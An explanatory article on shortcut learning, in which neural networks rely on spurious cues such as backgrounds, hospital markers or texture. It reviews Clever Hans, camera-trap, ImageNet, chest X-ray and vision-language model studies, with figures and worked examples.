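# Shortcut learning: how reliance on non-causal cues survives training that never punishes it

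## What a shortcut is, and when training punishes one

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained system, most often a neural network, to solve its task using a cue that correlates with the right answer but doesn't make it right. In a common example, an image classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on. It scores well as long as the cows in its test photographs stand on grass, but fails on a cow on a beach. Researchers also call the problem spurious correlation, dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse whose case is still unusually instructive because one experimenter explained it almost completely.

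Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, who believed he had taught the horse to count, add, read and keep track of the calendar. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. Von Osten charged no admission, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a vet and a circus manager, found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (first published in German in 1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he then tested the horse on the same kinds of problem with questioners who knew the answer and questioners who did not. When nobody present could see the number card, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials; when the questioner knew the card, he did so in 98% of 42. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the problems were repeated with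 a questioner who knew the sum, he got 29 of 31.

Hans also had to see the person who knew the answer. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and found that he got 89% of 56 answers right when the questioner stood in view, but only 2 of 35 when the questioner was hidden. By watching closely, Pfungst saw that people leaned forward a little after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count their heads jerked very slightly upward, without their knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results.

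Pfungst had to reconstruct the lessons in which Hans learned this, but his account fits what he measured. Von Osten set out wooden pins or balls, spoke the number words, and gave Hans a carrot when the count came out right, thinking he was rewarding arithmetic. The pins, balls and words changed from one exercise to the next. Von Osten's straightening up at the final tap was the "one constant element", and Hans earned the carrot by stopping at that movement.

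A similar story about rats rests on much weaker evidence. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, although rats can barely see colour. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer navigate the maze once the experimenters controlled for odour. The only source is one researcher's recollection, shared in conversation in the early 1990s and confirmed by email in 2019.

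### Rules, cues and scores

A decision rule is any fixed way of getting from an input to an answer, such as from a photograph to the word "cow" or from a question to a number of taps. A cue, or feature, is any property of the input that a rule can use to predict the answer. A neural network stores its decision rule in its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers.

Training usually starts from random parameters. The network produces an answer for each training case, and a loss function measures the mismatch between that answer and the correct label. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. With parameters θ, average loss L(θ) and step size η, each update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), and training repeats this many times. This standard method of minimising the average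 loss over the training cases is called empirical risk minimisation.

The loss depends only on outputs and labels, so two rules that give the same outputs on the training cases have the same loss, whatever part of the input they use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a network that learns to sort waterbirds from landbirds using pictures and labels, with no statement of what makes a bird a waterbird. Rules with equal scores are also treated alike when a developer picks the best of several trained models by score, and in natural selection, where the score is offspring. Selection, in this broad sense, is any process that keeps or changes decision rules by their score alone. The training environment is the source of the cases and scores, together with the correlations that hold in it.

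Developers usually check a network by setting aside a random part of their data before training and scoring the network on it afterwards. This is an in-distribution test, meaning that it uses new cases from the same source. It catches a network that has only memorised its training cases, but not one that uses grass to identify cows, because if 95% of the cows in the whole collection stand on grass, roughly 95% of those in the held-out part do too. An out-of-distribution test takes its cases from a source in which some correlation differs, and the difference between the two sources is called a distribution shift.

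*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a test of this kind on AI agents that choose between software tools. In training, factual questions came with a pair of formatting tags and usually needed a web search, while mathematics questions needed a Python interpreter. When the experimenters appended the tags to a mathematics question, the agent ran a web search.

### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested sets and illustrate them with a toy experiment. A small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the top left or bottom right.

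The outermost set contains all possible rules, including useless ones. "Answer star whenever there is a white pixel" is only in this set, because moons have white pixels too. The second set contains the rules that classify the training pictures correctly. Such a rule may rely on peculiarities of those pictures and fail on new ones from the same source, which is overfitting. The third set contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test. At least three very different rules do: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and by location. The innermost set contains the rules that still work as intended when size and location vary, which only the shape rule does of those three.

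The network had learned to tell the shapes apart by location. It did very well on new pictures with the usual layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted the shape. The location rule is not especially crude, since neither height nor side alone separates the stars from the moons and the network had to combine them. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned this rule because of its design, which applies the same small filters all over a picture.

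A spurious correlation is an association between a non-causal cue and the answer that holds in training but can fail elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails where such a correlation no longer holds.

Nothing in the star and moon pictures shows that shape is the right rule. If someone had wanted a device that reports which diagonal an object sits on, location would have been the intended rule and shape would have been irrelevant. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that a network cannot infer it from the training data. The bird survey has a clearer example, in which the background that misleads a classifier of bird species would be the relevant cue for a classifier of habitats. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) explain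 more generally that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that the developer's expectations, which are not in the data, single out one of them.

Researchers disagree about what counts as spurious. Bell and Wang read 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The most common standard, used in 126 papers, was whether a correlation generalises to unseen data. Other standards were whether it was relevant to the task, whether a human would use it, and whether it did harm. Even the generalisation standard requires human judgement, because no rule works under every conceivable shift and someone has to decide which shifts count. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also find no agreed formal definition. They list three in use: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature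 whose link to the label is non-causal, and a feature so brittle that tiny deliberate changes to the input overturn it.

These definitions pick out different things, and running them together causes trouble. A cue can be non-causal and perfectly dependable.

### Causes, effects and common causes

A causal cue is part of the process that makes the answer right, such as an animal's shape for the label "cow" or a cause of a disease for its diagnosis. A non-causal cue correlates with the answer for some other reason. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) distinguishes three such reasons.

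The answer may cause the cue. When Hans's taps reached the number the questioner had in mind, the questioner's head jerked, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could get Hans to tap fourteen for 3 plus 4 by holding back the jerk, because this changed the cue but not the sum.

A cue and the outcome it predicts may share a common cause. In Bell and Wang's example, the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Shining a lamp on the sea would not raise it, but a model that predicted the tidal range from moonlight might do fairly well, and would continue to do so as long as the moon kept its orbit.

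The link between the cue and the label may instead come from how people gathered the data. If every waterbird picture in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, the signature predicts the label perfectly within the collection but has no predictive value outside it.

Kaur and colleagues show that, under special conditions, the data can reveal which of these applies, for instance when the records include every relevant attribute and all the correlated ones have the same kind of link to the label. In general, the data are not enough, and someone has to supply the knowledge from outside.

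Causal cues often remain reliable when the surroundings change, but not always. The usual argument for preferring them assumes that the mechanism leading from causes to outcome stays the same, which can be false. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, discuss a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in its training records because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. In the paper's causal diagram, asthma affects survival through that admission policy, so the link is causal but unstable. Had doctors used the model to decide whom to admit, it would have rated asthmatic patients as low risk before anyone had treated them.

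### When training punishes a cue

A training environment punishes a cue to the extent that following it scores lower than following an available alternative would. The punishment therefore depends heavily on which alternatives are available, as an invented example shows.

A classifier might be trained on 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of other animals. A rule based on shape labels 900 correctly, missing animals that are dim, cropped or half hidden. A rule that answers "cow" whenever it finds grass labels 950 correctly, missing only the 50 photographs that contradict it, such as cows on beaches or goats in meadows. Selecting the rule with the higher score still favors the grass rule, even though these 50 photographs are in the training data and it is penalized for each one, because the shape rule is penalized for 100 errors.

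If grass gives the right label at rate q, the grass rule makes 1000(1 − q) errors, while the shape rule still makes 100.

| Agreement q | Errors by grass | Errors by shape | Extra errors from following grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 100 | 400 |

At q = 1 there are no contradicting cases. In the stars and moons example, location and shape never disagreed in the training pictures, so both rules scored perfectly and the data gave no reason to prefer either. When q is between 0.90 and 1, there are contradicting cases, but too few for shape to score higher, so a developer would be wrong to feel reassured by finding some beach cows in the collection. Below 0.90 there are enough, and shape scores higher. Even then, training may not produce the shape rule, because gradient descent improves a single rule in small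 steps and tends to reach easy cues first.

The threshold of 0.90 is the shape rule's own accuracy. If the best available alternative is right at rate a, following the cue lowers accuracy by a − q, so the environment punishes the cue only when q is below a. If better photographs lifted the shape rule to 990 correct answers, the same 50 contradicting cases, which are now too few, would be enough to punish the cue. Hans's cue also failed sometimes. Von Osten's movements could come too early, and for that reason Hans needed four attempts at a count of 20 before one large audience. But Hans could not count, and nothing else he could do would have earned him more carrots than following the cue.

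A network can also use both cues. Suppose the 100 photographs that the shape rule gets wrong and the 50 that the grass rule gets wrong do not overlap. A rule that used shape where the outline was clear and grass elsewhere would get all 1,000 right, but would still depend on grass for a tenth of its answers. Similarly, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that, during training, carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but carries none once the model is in use. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved that spurious correlations can improve in-distribution performance in the regression models they study. When a spurious correlation does this, a score on the training distribution gives no reason to drop the cue.

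How accuracy is scored also matters. The photographs fall into four groups by label and cue: cows on grass, cows elsewhere, other animals on grass, and other animals elsewhere. The 50 contradicting photographs are the minority examples, where the spurious correlation does not hold. The grass rule gets all of them wrong, so although its average accuracy is 95%, its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy in the group where it does worst) is zero. If the shape rule errs at the same rate in every group, it scores 90% in each. A developer who ranked the two rules by worst-group accuracy would therefore choose the shape rule from the same photographs.

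Whether that would be the better choice depends on where the classifier is used next. Subbaswamy and colleagues found a trade-off, in theory and in simulated and real data: models that rely only on stable relationships do best in the worst environment, while models that use unstable ones can do better on average. The grass rule gives 50 more correct answers per thousand when a user's photographs keep coming from the same pastures, but 400 fewer when they show grass at random.

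## Backgrounds, scenes and hospital markers in images

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image-tagging service on three photographs. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For another seaside picture, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal". These photographs illustrate the problem but don't measure it, because the animal's angle or size, rather than the background, might have caused the errors. Beery and colleagues therefore looked for pictures in which nobody had chosen the scene.

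### Animals at familiar and unfamiliar cameras

Beery and colleagues used images from camera traps, which biologists fix in one spot to take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The background hardly changes between a camera's pictures, and no photographer frames the shot. The researchers picked 20 camera locations in the American Southwest at random, with 57,868 images that experts had sorted into 15 kinds of animal or marked as empty. All the cameras were in one region, so the same species could appear at any of them.

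But each location had its own mix of species. If one camera photographs mostly coyotes, the rocks and bushes in front of it predict "coyote", and a classifier can label that camera's images more accurately by memorising them. Any collection from a few fixed places is likely to contain such a correlation, though nobody puts it there on purpose.

Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on animal pictures that ten cameras took on even days. They then tested it on pictures from the same cameras on odd days and on pictors from nine other cameras. Alternating the days kept the seasons and vegetation about the same in training and in the test at familiar locations, so that test was cleanly in-distribution. The classifier misidentified 19.06% of the animals at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of cameras, so it probably doesn't explain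 the difference.

Beery and colleagues trained and tested a second classifier on pictures cropped to a box around the animal. Its error was 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. The remaining gap could come from background left inside the rectangular crop or from other differences between cameras. Some lit the night with infrared and others with a white flash, and lighting and viewpoint also varied. The experiment measured how much error rose at new locations, but not how much any one cue contributed.

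Moving a model to a more distant location lowers accuracy further and makes the cause harder to identify. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) wrote that accuracy sometimes collapsed when a model was used in a new region, and blamed both the new backgrounds and species missing from the training data. Missing species are not a shortcut problem, because even a classifier that relied on the right cues could not name a species it was never trained on. The paper proposed using a general detector to find the animals first, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled local pictures. The problem persists, and *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 images, alongside pictures from the Serengeti, to test how well models carry over from one region to another.

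### Swapping the background

People photograph insects on leaves and fish in water, so a photograph's background correlates with its subject without anyone intending it. To measure the effect of the background by itself, researchers have to change it and leave the subject alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was then the standard test of image classifiers. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and made altered versions of the pictures.

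One set of altered photographs had the object removed. Networks trained on these background-only pictures classified new ones correctly 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, and did about as well on the original photographs. A little of this accuracy came from the method, because the size of the hole reveals the size of the missing object. A network trained only on objects against black, which had never seen a background, still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

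In another set, Xiao and colleagues cut the object out and pasted it onto the background of a different picture, either from the same class or from a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background's class. They call this difference the background gap, and it was between 13 and 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes. The table shows the least and most accurate of the five networks.

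| Test pictures | Least accurate network | Most accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.7% | 97.6% |
| Background only | 41.5% | 45.7% |
| Object on a background of its own class | 76.2% | 91.0% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 54.2% | 78.0% |
| Background gap (points) | 22.0 | 13.0 |

The better network was slightly better at classifying images from the background alone, and much harder to mislead with a background when the object was present. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on the whole of ImageNet. They write in their abstract that more accurate models depend on backgrounds less, which is true of how much backgrounds mislead the models but leaves out their improved accuracy on backgrounds alone. A network can get better at recognizing both objects and backgrounds, and one that does has less need to rely on the background.

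The study's most quoted result is that, for 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find at least one background that made the network name the background's class. This is a worst case found by searching through many backgrounds, so it doesn't measure how often the network fails in ordinary use. Still, the most effective insect backgrounds made one network answer "insect" for up to 52% of objects that were not insects.

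They also estimated that a network trained on the original pictures needed the background for about 35% of its test pictures, which it classified correctly when whole but got wrong once the object was placed on a random background. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because pasting an object onto a background from its own class, which should do no harm, already lowered the five networks' accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

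When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label, its reliance on backgrounds largely disappeared. It scored 17.3 points higher on random backgrounds than a network trained on the original pictures, and its score on backgrounds alone fell to about 15%. It also did somewhat worse on ordinary photographs, where the background would have helped.

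Training on all of ImageNet, which has many more classes and pictures, also reduced the background gap, to between 6 and 14 points, though it wasn't designed to. Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason but left the question open. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by at most 2.3 points, and training on more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it.

### How disease rates turn a hospital's mark into a predictor

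The hospital where a chest X-ray was taken is something like the location of a photograph. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

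A network can use a difference in rates between hospitals only if it can tell which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Some of the evidence was in obvious features, such as the marker that distinguishes the patient's left side from the right, and some was spread over much of the image.

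If a developer pools the Mount Sinai and NIH images to train a pneumonia detector, about 10% of the pooled images show pneumonia. A network that can't tell the images apart does best by giving each one a 10% probability of pneumonia. If it detects the hospital's mark, it can give 34% to every Mount Sinai image and 1% to every NIH image. The usual loss for such tasks is cross-entropy, which is high when a network gives the correct label a low probability. On the published case counts, using the mark lowers the average loss by about a third, from about 0.33 to 0.22, without any information about the lungs.

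Test scores improve as well. Zech and colleagues scored their detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pooled images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without it. In 73% of random pairs, therefore, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, and a rule based only on the hospital ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital and the rule is right half the time. Its expected AUC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images.

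The detector trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, and 0.815 on the Indiana images. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Every image from a single hospital carries the same mark, so the mark can't help to rank one image above another within Mount Sinai, NIH or Indiana. The detector read Indiana's X-rays about as well as Mount Sinai's, which suggests that it didn't get worse at reading X-rays from a new hospital. The 0.931 overstated its skill because much of that score came from telling the two hospitals apart. The Indiana figure is imprecise, since only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia.

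Hospitals differ in more than their disease rates, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the rates. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with pneumonia in 5% of every set. When the two hospitals had the same rate, the detector did about equally well on new images from those hospitals and on images from Indiana. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the detector scored higher on the pooled images from the two hospitals but not on those from Indiana, regardless of which hospital had the higher rate. This is the study's most direct evidence that the difference in rates, rather than some peculiarity of Mount Sinai, produced the inflated score.

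Training on one hospital at a time removes this incentive, but detectors trained this way still sometimes did worse at other hospitals. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH, and one trained at the NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images than on images from its own hospital. Zech and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't fully identify what else differed between the hospitals. The same problem can also arise within a hospital, because their networks could recognise which department an image came from, and an emergency department and an inpatient ward may have quite different rates of disease.

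Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often took positive X-rays from one public collection and negative ones from another, so the rate of disease was close to 100% in one source and zero in the other. Any mark of the source then predicted the label almost perfectly. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that detectors trained on such data looked accurate on held-out images but did much worse on images from other hospitals, and that they responded to features such as side markers and text near the edge of the image. Because each label had its own source, a detector had almost nothing to gain from learning to recognise the disease, whereas a detector trained on the Mount Sinai data could still improve on the shortcut by learning to recognise pneumonia.

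A cruder check is to cover the part of the image a doctor would look at. According to *Mask of Truth*, classifiers trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, performed above chance however the researchers masked the clinically relevant area. Such a result alone doesn't show which cue the classifiers used. Even the shape of a mask can reveal something about what it covers, as the holes in the ImageNet pictures showed.

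### Broad pretraining and the errors of GPT-4o

The classifiers described so far each learned from one fairly narrow collection of images. Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, first train on enormous amounts of varied images and text, mostly from the web. This variety may weaken spurious correlations, since the training data will include plenty of umbrellas in sunshine. But umbrellas are still a good predictor of rain in web images, so the sunny pictures may be too few for training to penalize reliance on the cue.

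Nobody can list the correlations in such a collection, let alone count how often each one fails. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then used GPT-4o to pick out the errors that a spurious correlation could explain, 1,717 in all, and to identify the misleading cue in each. Human reviewers checked all of these, corrected the proposed cue where necessary, and kept 194.

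Up to this point, the proposed cause of each error was untested and came partly from the model that had made the error. To test it, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe two scenes for every remaining question, one with the cue and one without, with the same right answer in both. For a weather question with the answer "sunny", both scenes were sunny, but only one contained a person with an umbrella. An image generator drew ten pictures of each scene, and people checked that the pictures matched the descriptions. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max) scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the cue.

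Of the 194 explanations that human reviewers had accepted, 70 (36%) failed this test, meaning that changing the supposed cause of the model's error produced no support for them. This is a good reason to distrust explanations of single errors, including the cow on the beach. The test is also lenient. With ten pictures of each kind, a 30-point difference is only three pictures, so a few questions may have passed by luck.

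The 124 that passed make up the SpuriVerse benchmark, each with its original photograph and the ten generated pictures that contain the cue. In about a third of them, the cue is an object that usually accompanies the wrong answer, as when a model takes someone walking with ski poles to be skiing. In slightly more, the model's answer reflects the most eye-catching thing in the picture rather than the person or object in question. Some of the smaller categories only loosely fit the definition of a spurious correlation, since a model that mistakes a mannequin for a person may lack the visual ability to tell them apart.

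Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from spring 2025. On the original photographs, all 15 scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The best was a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with 35.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 31.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25.7% and GPT-4o 17.3%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 68% and 85%.

GPT-4o's low score means little, because the photographs were chosen from its own errors. The other models' scores are more informative. Random guessing would score about 41%, so models that score 25% or 30% must be picking particular wrong answers more often than chance, and these are evidently often the same ones GPT-4o picked. The generated pictures were easier, but the best score on them, 50.5% by OpenAI's o4-mini, is still more than 30 points below that model's score on ordinary questions.

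Yang and colleagues told three of the models that a picture might contain misleading features and asked them to describe these before answering. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16% to 42%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 38% to 52%. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 25% and did not help the other two models.

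Further training helped much more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on most of the 124 correlations and tested them on correlations held back from training. A model that had learned only that umbrellas don't prove rain would not have done better on a question about ski poles.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama, held-out misleading photographs | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, held-out misleading photographs | Qwen, ordinary questions |
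|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on the generated pictures roughly doubled the models' accuracy on kinds of misleading photographs they had never trained on. It also lowered Llama's score on ordinary questions by 17 points and Qwen's by 14. Yang and colleagues varied the share of misleading pictures in the training set and found that larger gains came with larger losses.

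The researchers read the gain as a general skill of attending to the whole scene and not only to its most obvious feature, and they read the loss as a sign that models owe part of their ordinary accuracy to shortcuts. Both may be right, but a model could also do well on the misleading pictures by learning a new shortcut, which is to avoid the obvious answer, since the answer that the cue suggests is always wrong in those pictures. It would then fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The mixed training set discourages this shortcut because the obvious answer is sometimes right, and models trained on it kept most of the gain and recovered about half of the loss. The held-out test has only about 25 photographs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

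For an earlier benchmark, MM-SpuBench, released in 2024, Ye and colleagues showed a model a picture and asked it directly which of four features, one core and three spurious, best identifies an object. Yang and colleagues point out that this tests what a model reports rather than what it uses. A model might name the wrong feature and still recognise the object by the right one, and presumably it can also name the right feature while relying on a wrong one.

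### X-ray reports in 2026

Vision-language models now write whole radiology reports, not just a probability of pneumonia. Researchers usually score these reports by comparing them with a radiologist's, and a model can score quite well by writing what reports usually contain. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé et al., 2026), a benchmark, instead checks whether each finding depends on the part of the X-ray that shows it.

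Ruffini and colleagues used two image collections in which boxes mark where each abnormality is, and covered selected boxes. They call it a direct shortcut when a model still reports a finding after its visual evidence is covered. In a contextual shortcut, the evidence stays visible, but the model stops reporting the finding once other diseases in the image are covered. Contextual shortcuts are useful in training when diseases often occur together, because one helps predict another. The amount of each shortcut varied widely across eight current models and between the two collections. The models that wrote the best reports by the usual measures weren't necessarily the ones that relied most on the right part of the image.

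Covering part of an X-ray can change a model's answers simply because a black rectangle is unusual. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), an audit from the same month, controls for this. In 452 cases, the researchers blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked and, separately, a region of the same size elsewhere, normally its mirror image on the other side of the chest. They counted a model as using the marked region only to the extent that its answers changed more when that region was covered than when the other one was.

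Zech and colleagues' detector found its cue, the hospital's mark, in the X-ray, but some newer models scored well with little use of the image. The question alone gave them enough of a cue, because the name of a finding partly indicates how likely it is. Models that received only the text came close to the accuracy of models that also received the X-ray. Only models that did use the image reached the level of radiologists.

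### Easy questions at the end of 2026

Researchers have also continued to separate objects from scenes in ordinary pictures. *How Far Is Too Far?* (November 2026) mainly reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance. Its control images show an object alone on black, on white and on random noise. Using three backgrounds makes it easier to tell whether a model has trouble with the object or with one of the backgrounds.

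Models have improved greatly since the ones in SpuriVerse. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

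These questions are harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. Even so, 96% is far above the below-chance scores of 2025, though the two results aren't directly comparable because most of the exam doesn't set a misleading cue against the right answer.

Inconsistency doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut either. A model that made random errors on 3% of its answers, without relying on any wrong cue, would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. In the mug example, a model might give the total number because questions about mugs usually ask for that, which would be a shortcut. It could also give the same wrong answer without a shortcut, by overlooking a faint wisp of steam. To tell these causes apart, someone would have to add steaming mugs and leave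 the others alone, which changes the total but not the right answer, and check whether the model's answer rises with the total.

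## Texture and shape: a finding that was revised

Until about 2018, many researchers believed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise an object by combining edges into parts and parts into a whole shape, much as people seem to. But networks could still classify pictures after researchers scrambled the shapes in them, and they did badly on line drawings. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed that the networks relied mainly on texture, such as the wrinkles of an elephant's skin. The question mattered to neuroscientists, who were using these networks as models of human vision, and to engineers, because noise, rain and snow disturb an object's surface more than its outline.

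### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 mixed images. One showed a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for that image.

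Ten people saw each mixed image briefly and clicked on one of the 16 categories. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50 the figure was 22.1%, and for the other three networks it was between 17% and 43%.

To test whether the networks' design was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues gave every photograph in ImageNet the style of a randomly chosen painting. Surface patterns no longer predicted the label, but outlines mostly survived. When a ResNet-50 trained on these images gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture, it chose the shape 81% of the time, so its design did not prevent it from using shape.

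Training on repainted images carried over to ordinary photographs much better than the reverse. The ordinary ResNet-50 had the right label among its five best guesses (top-5 accuracy) for 92.9% of ordinary photographs and 16.4% of repainted ones. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images scored 79.0% on those and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which it had not seen in that training. It also coped better with almost every kind of distortion except blur. Geirhos and colleagues asked, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" and suggested that ordinary networks use texture as a shortcut.

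### Networks that see only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019) provided evidence that local detail is nearly enough to classify images, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They modified ResNet-50 so that it scores each small patch of an image separately for every class, averages the scores over all patches, and picks the class with the highest average. This network, called a BagNet, cannot use the arrangement of the patches, so an image of five loose wheels could score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

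A BagNet limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, from images of 224 by 224, reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. One limited to patches of 17 by 17 pixels reached 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 made deep learning standard in image recognition. Restricting a network to small patches therefore lowers its accuracy on ImageNet only mildly. The restriction lowers accuracy much more on the repainted images, where Geirhos and colleagues measured 48.9% for a BagNet with 33-pixel patches and 79.0% for the full ResNet-50.

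The patches that counted most were often small shapes rather than textures. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks and often took the keys of a typewriter as evidence for a handheld computer. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people like to be photographed holding up their catch. The experiment shows that a model can classify many ImageNet images from local evidence alone, which is a broader claim than that it can do so from texture.

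VGG-16, an older network, behaved much like a BagNet, and its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when the researchers scrambled images while preserving their local statistics. But distant parts of an image interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks, so it doesn't follow that ordinary networks ignore the whole image.

### Crops, blur and colour

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, investigated where the preference for texture comes from. They first trained new networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, some to name the shape and others to name the texture. In the cleanest version, each image was a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the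 small one, so convolutional networks evidently have no general difficulty with shape.

The networks' preference for texture came mainly from the training images and from augmentation, which means altering those images at random to add variety. A standard augmentation cuts out a random piece of the picture, sometimes only 8% of it, and enlarges it. The network may then see a patch of fur with no outline, still labelled "cat", which makes shape a less dependable cue than texture. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, the proportion of ResNet-50's answers that matched shape, out of those that matched either shape or texture, rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They raised it further by adding other augmentations one by one.

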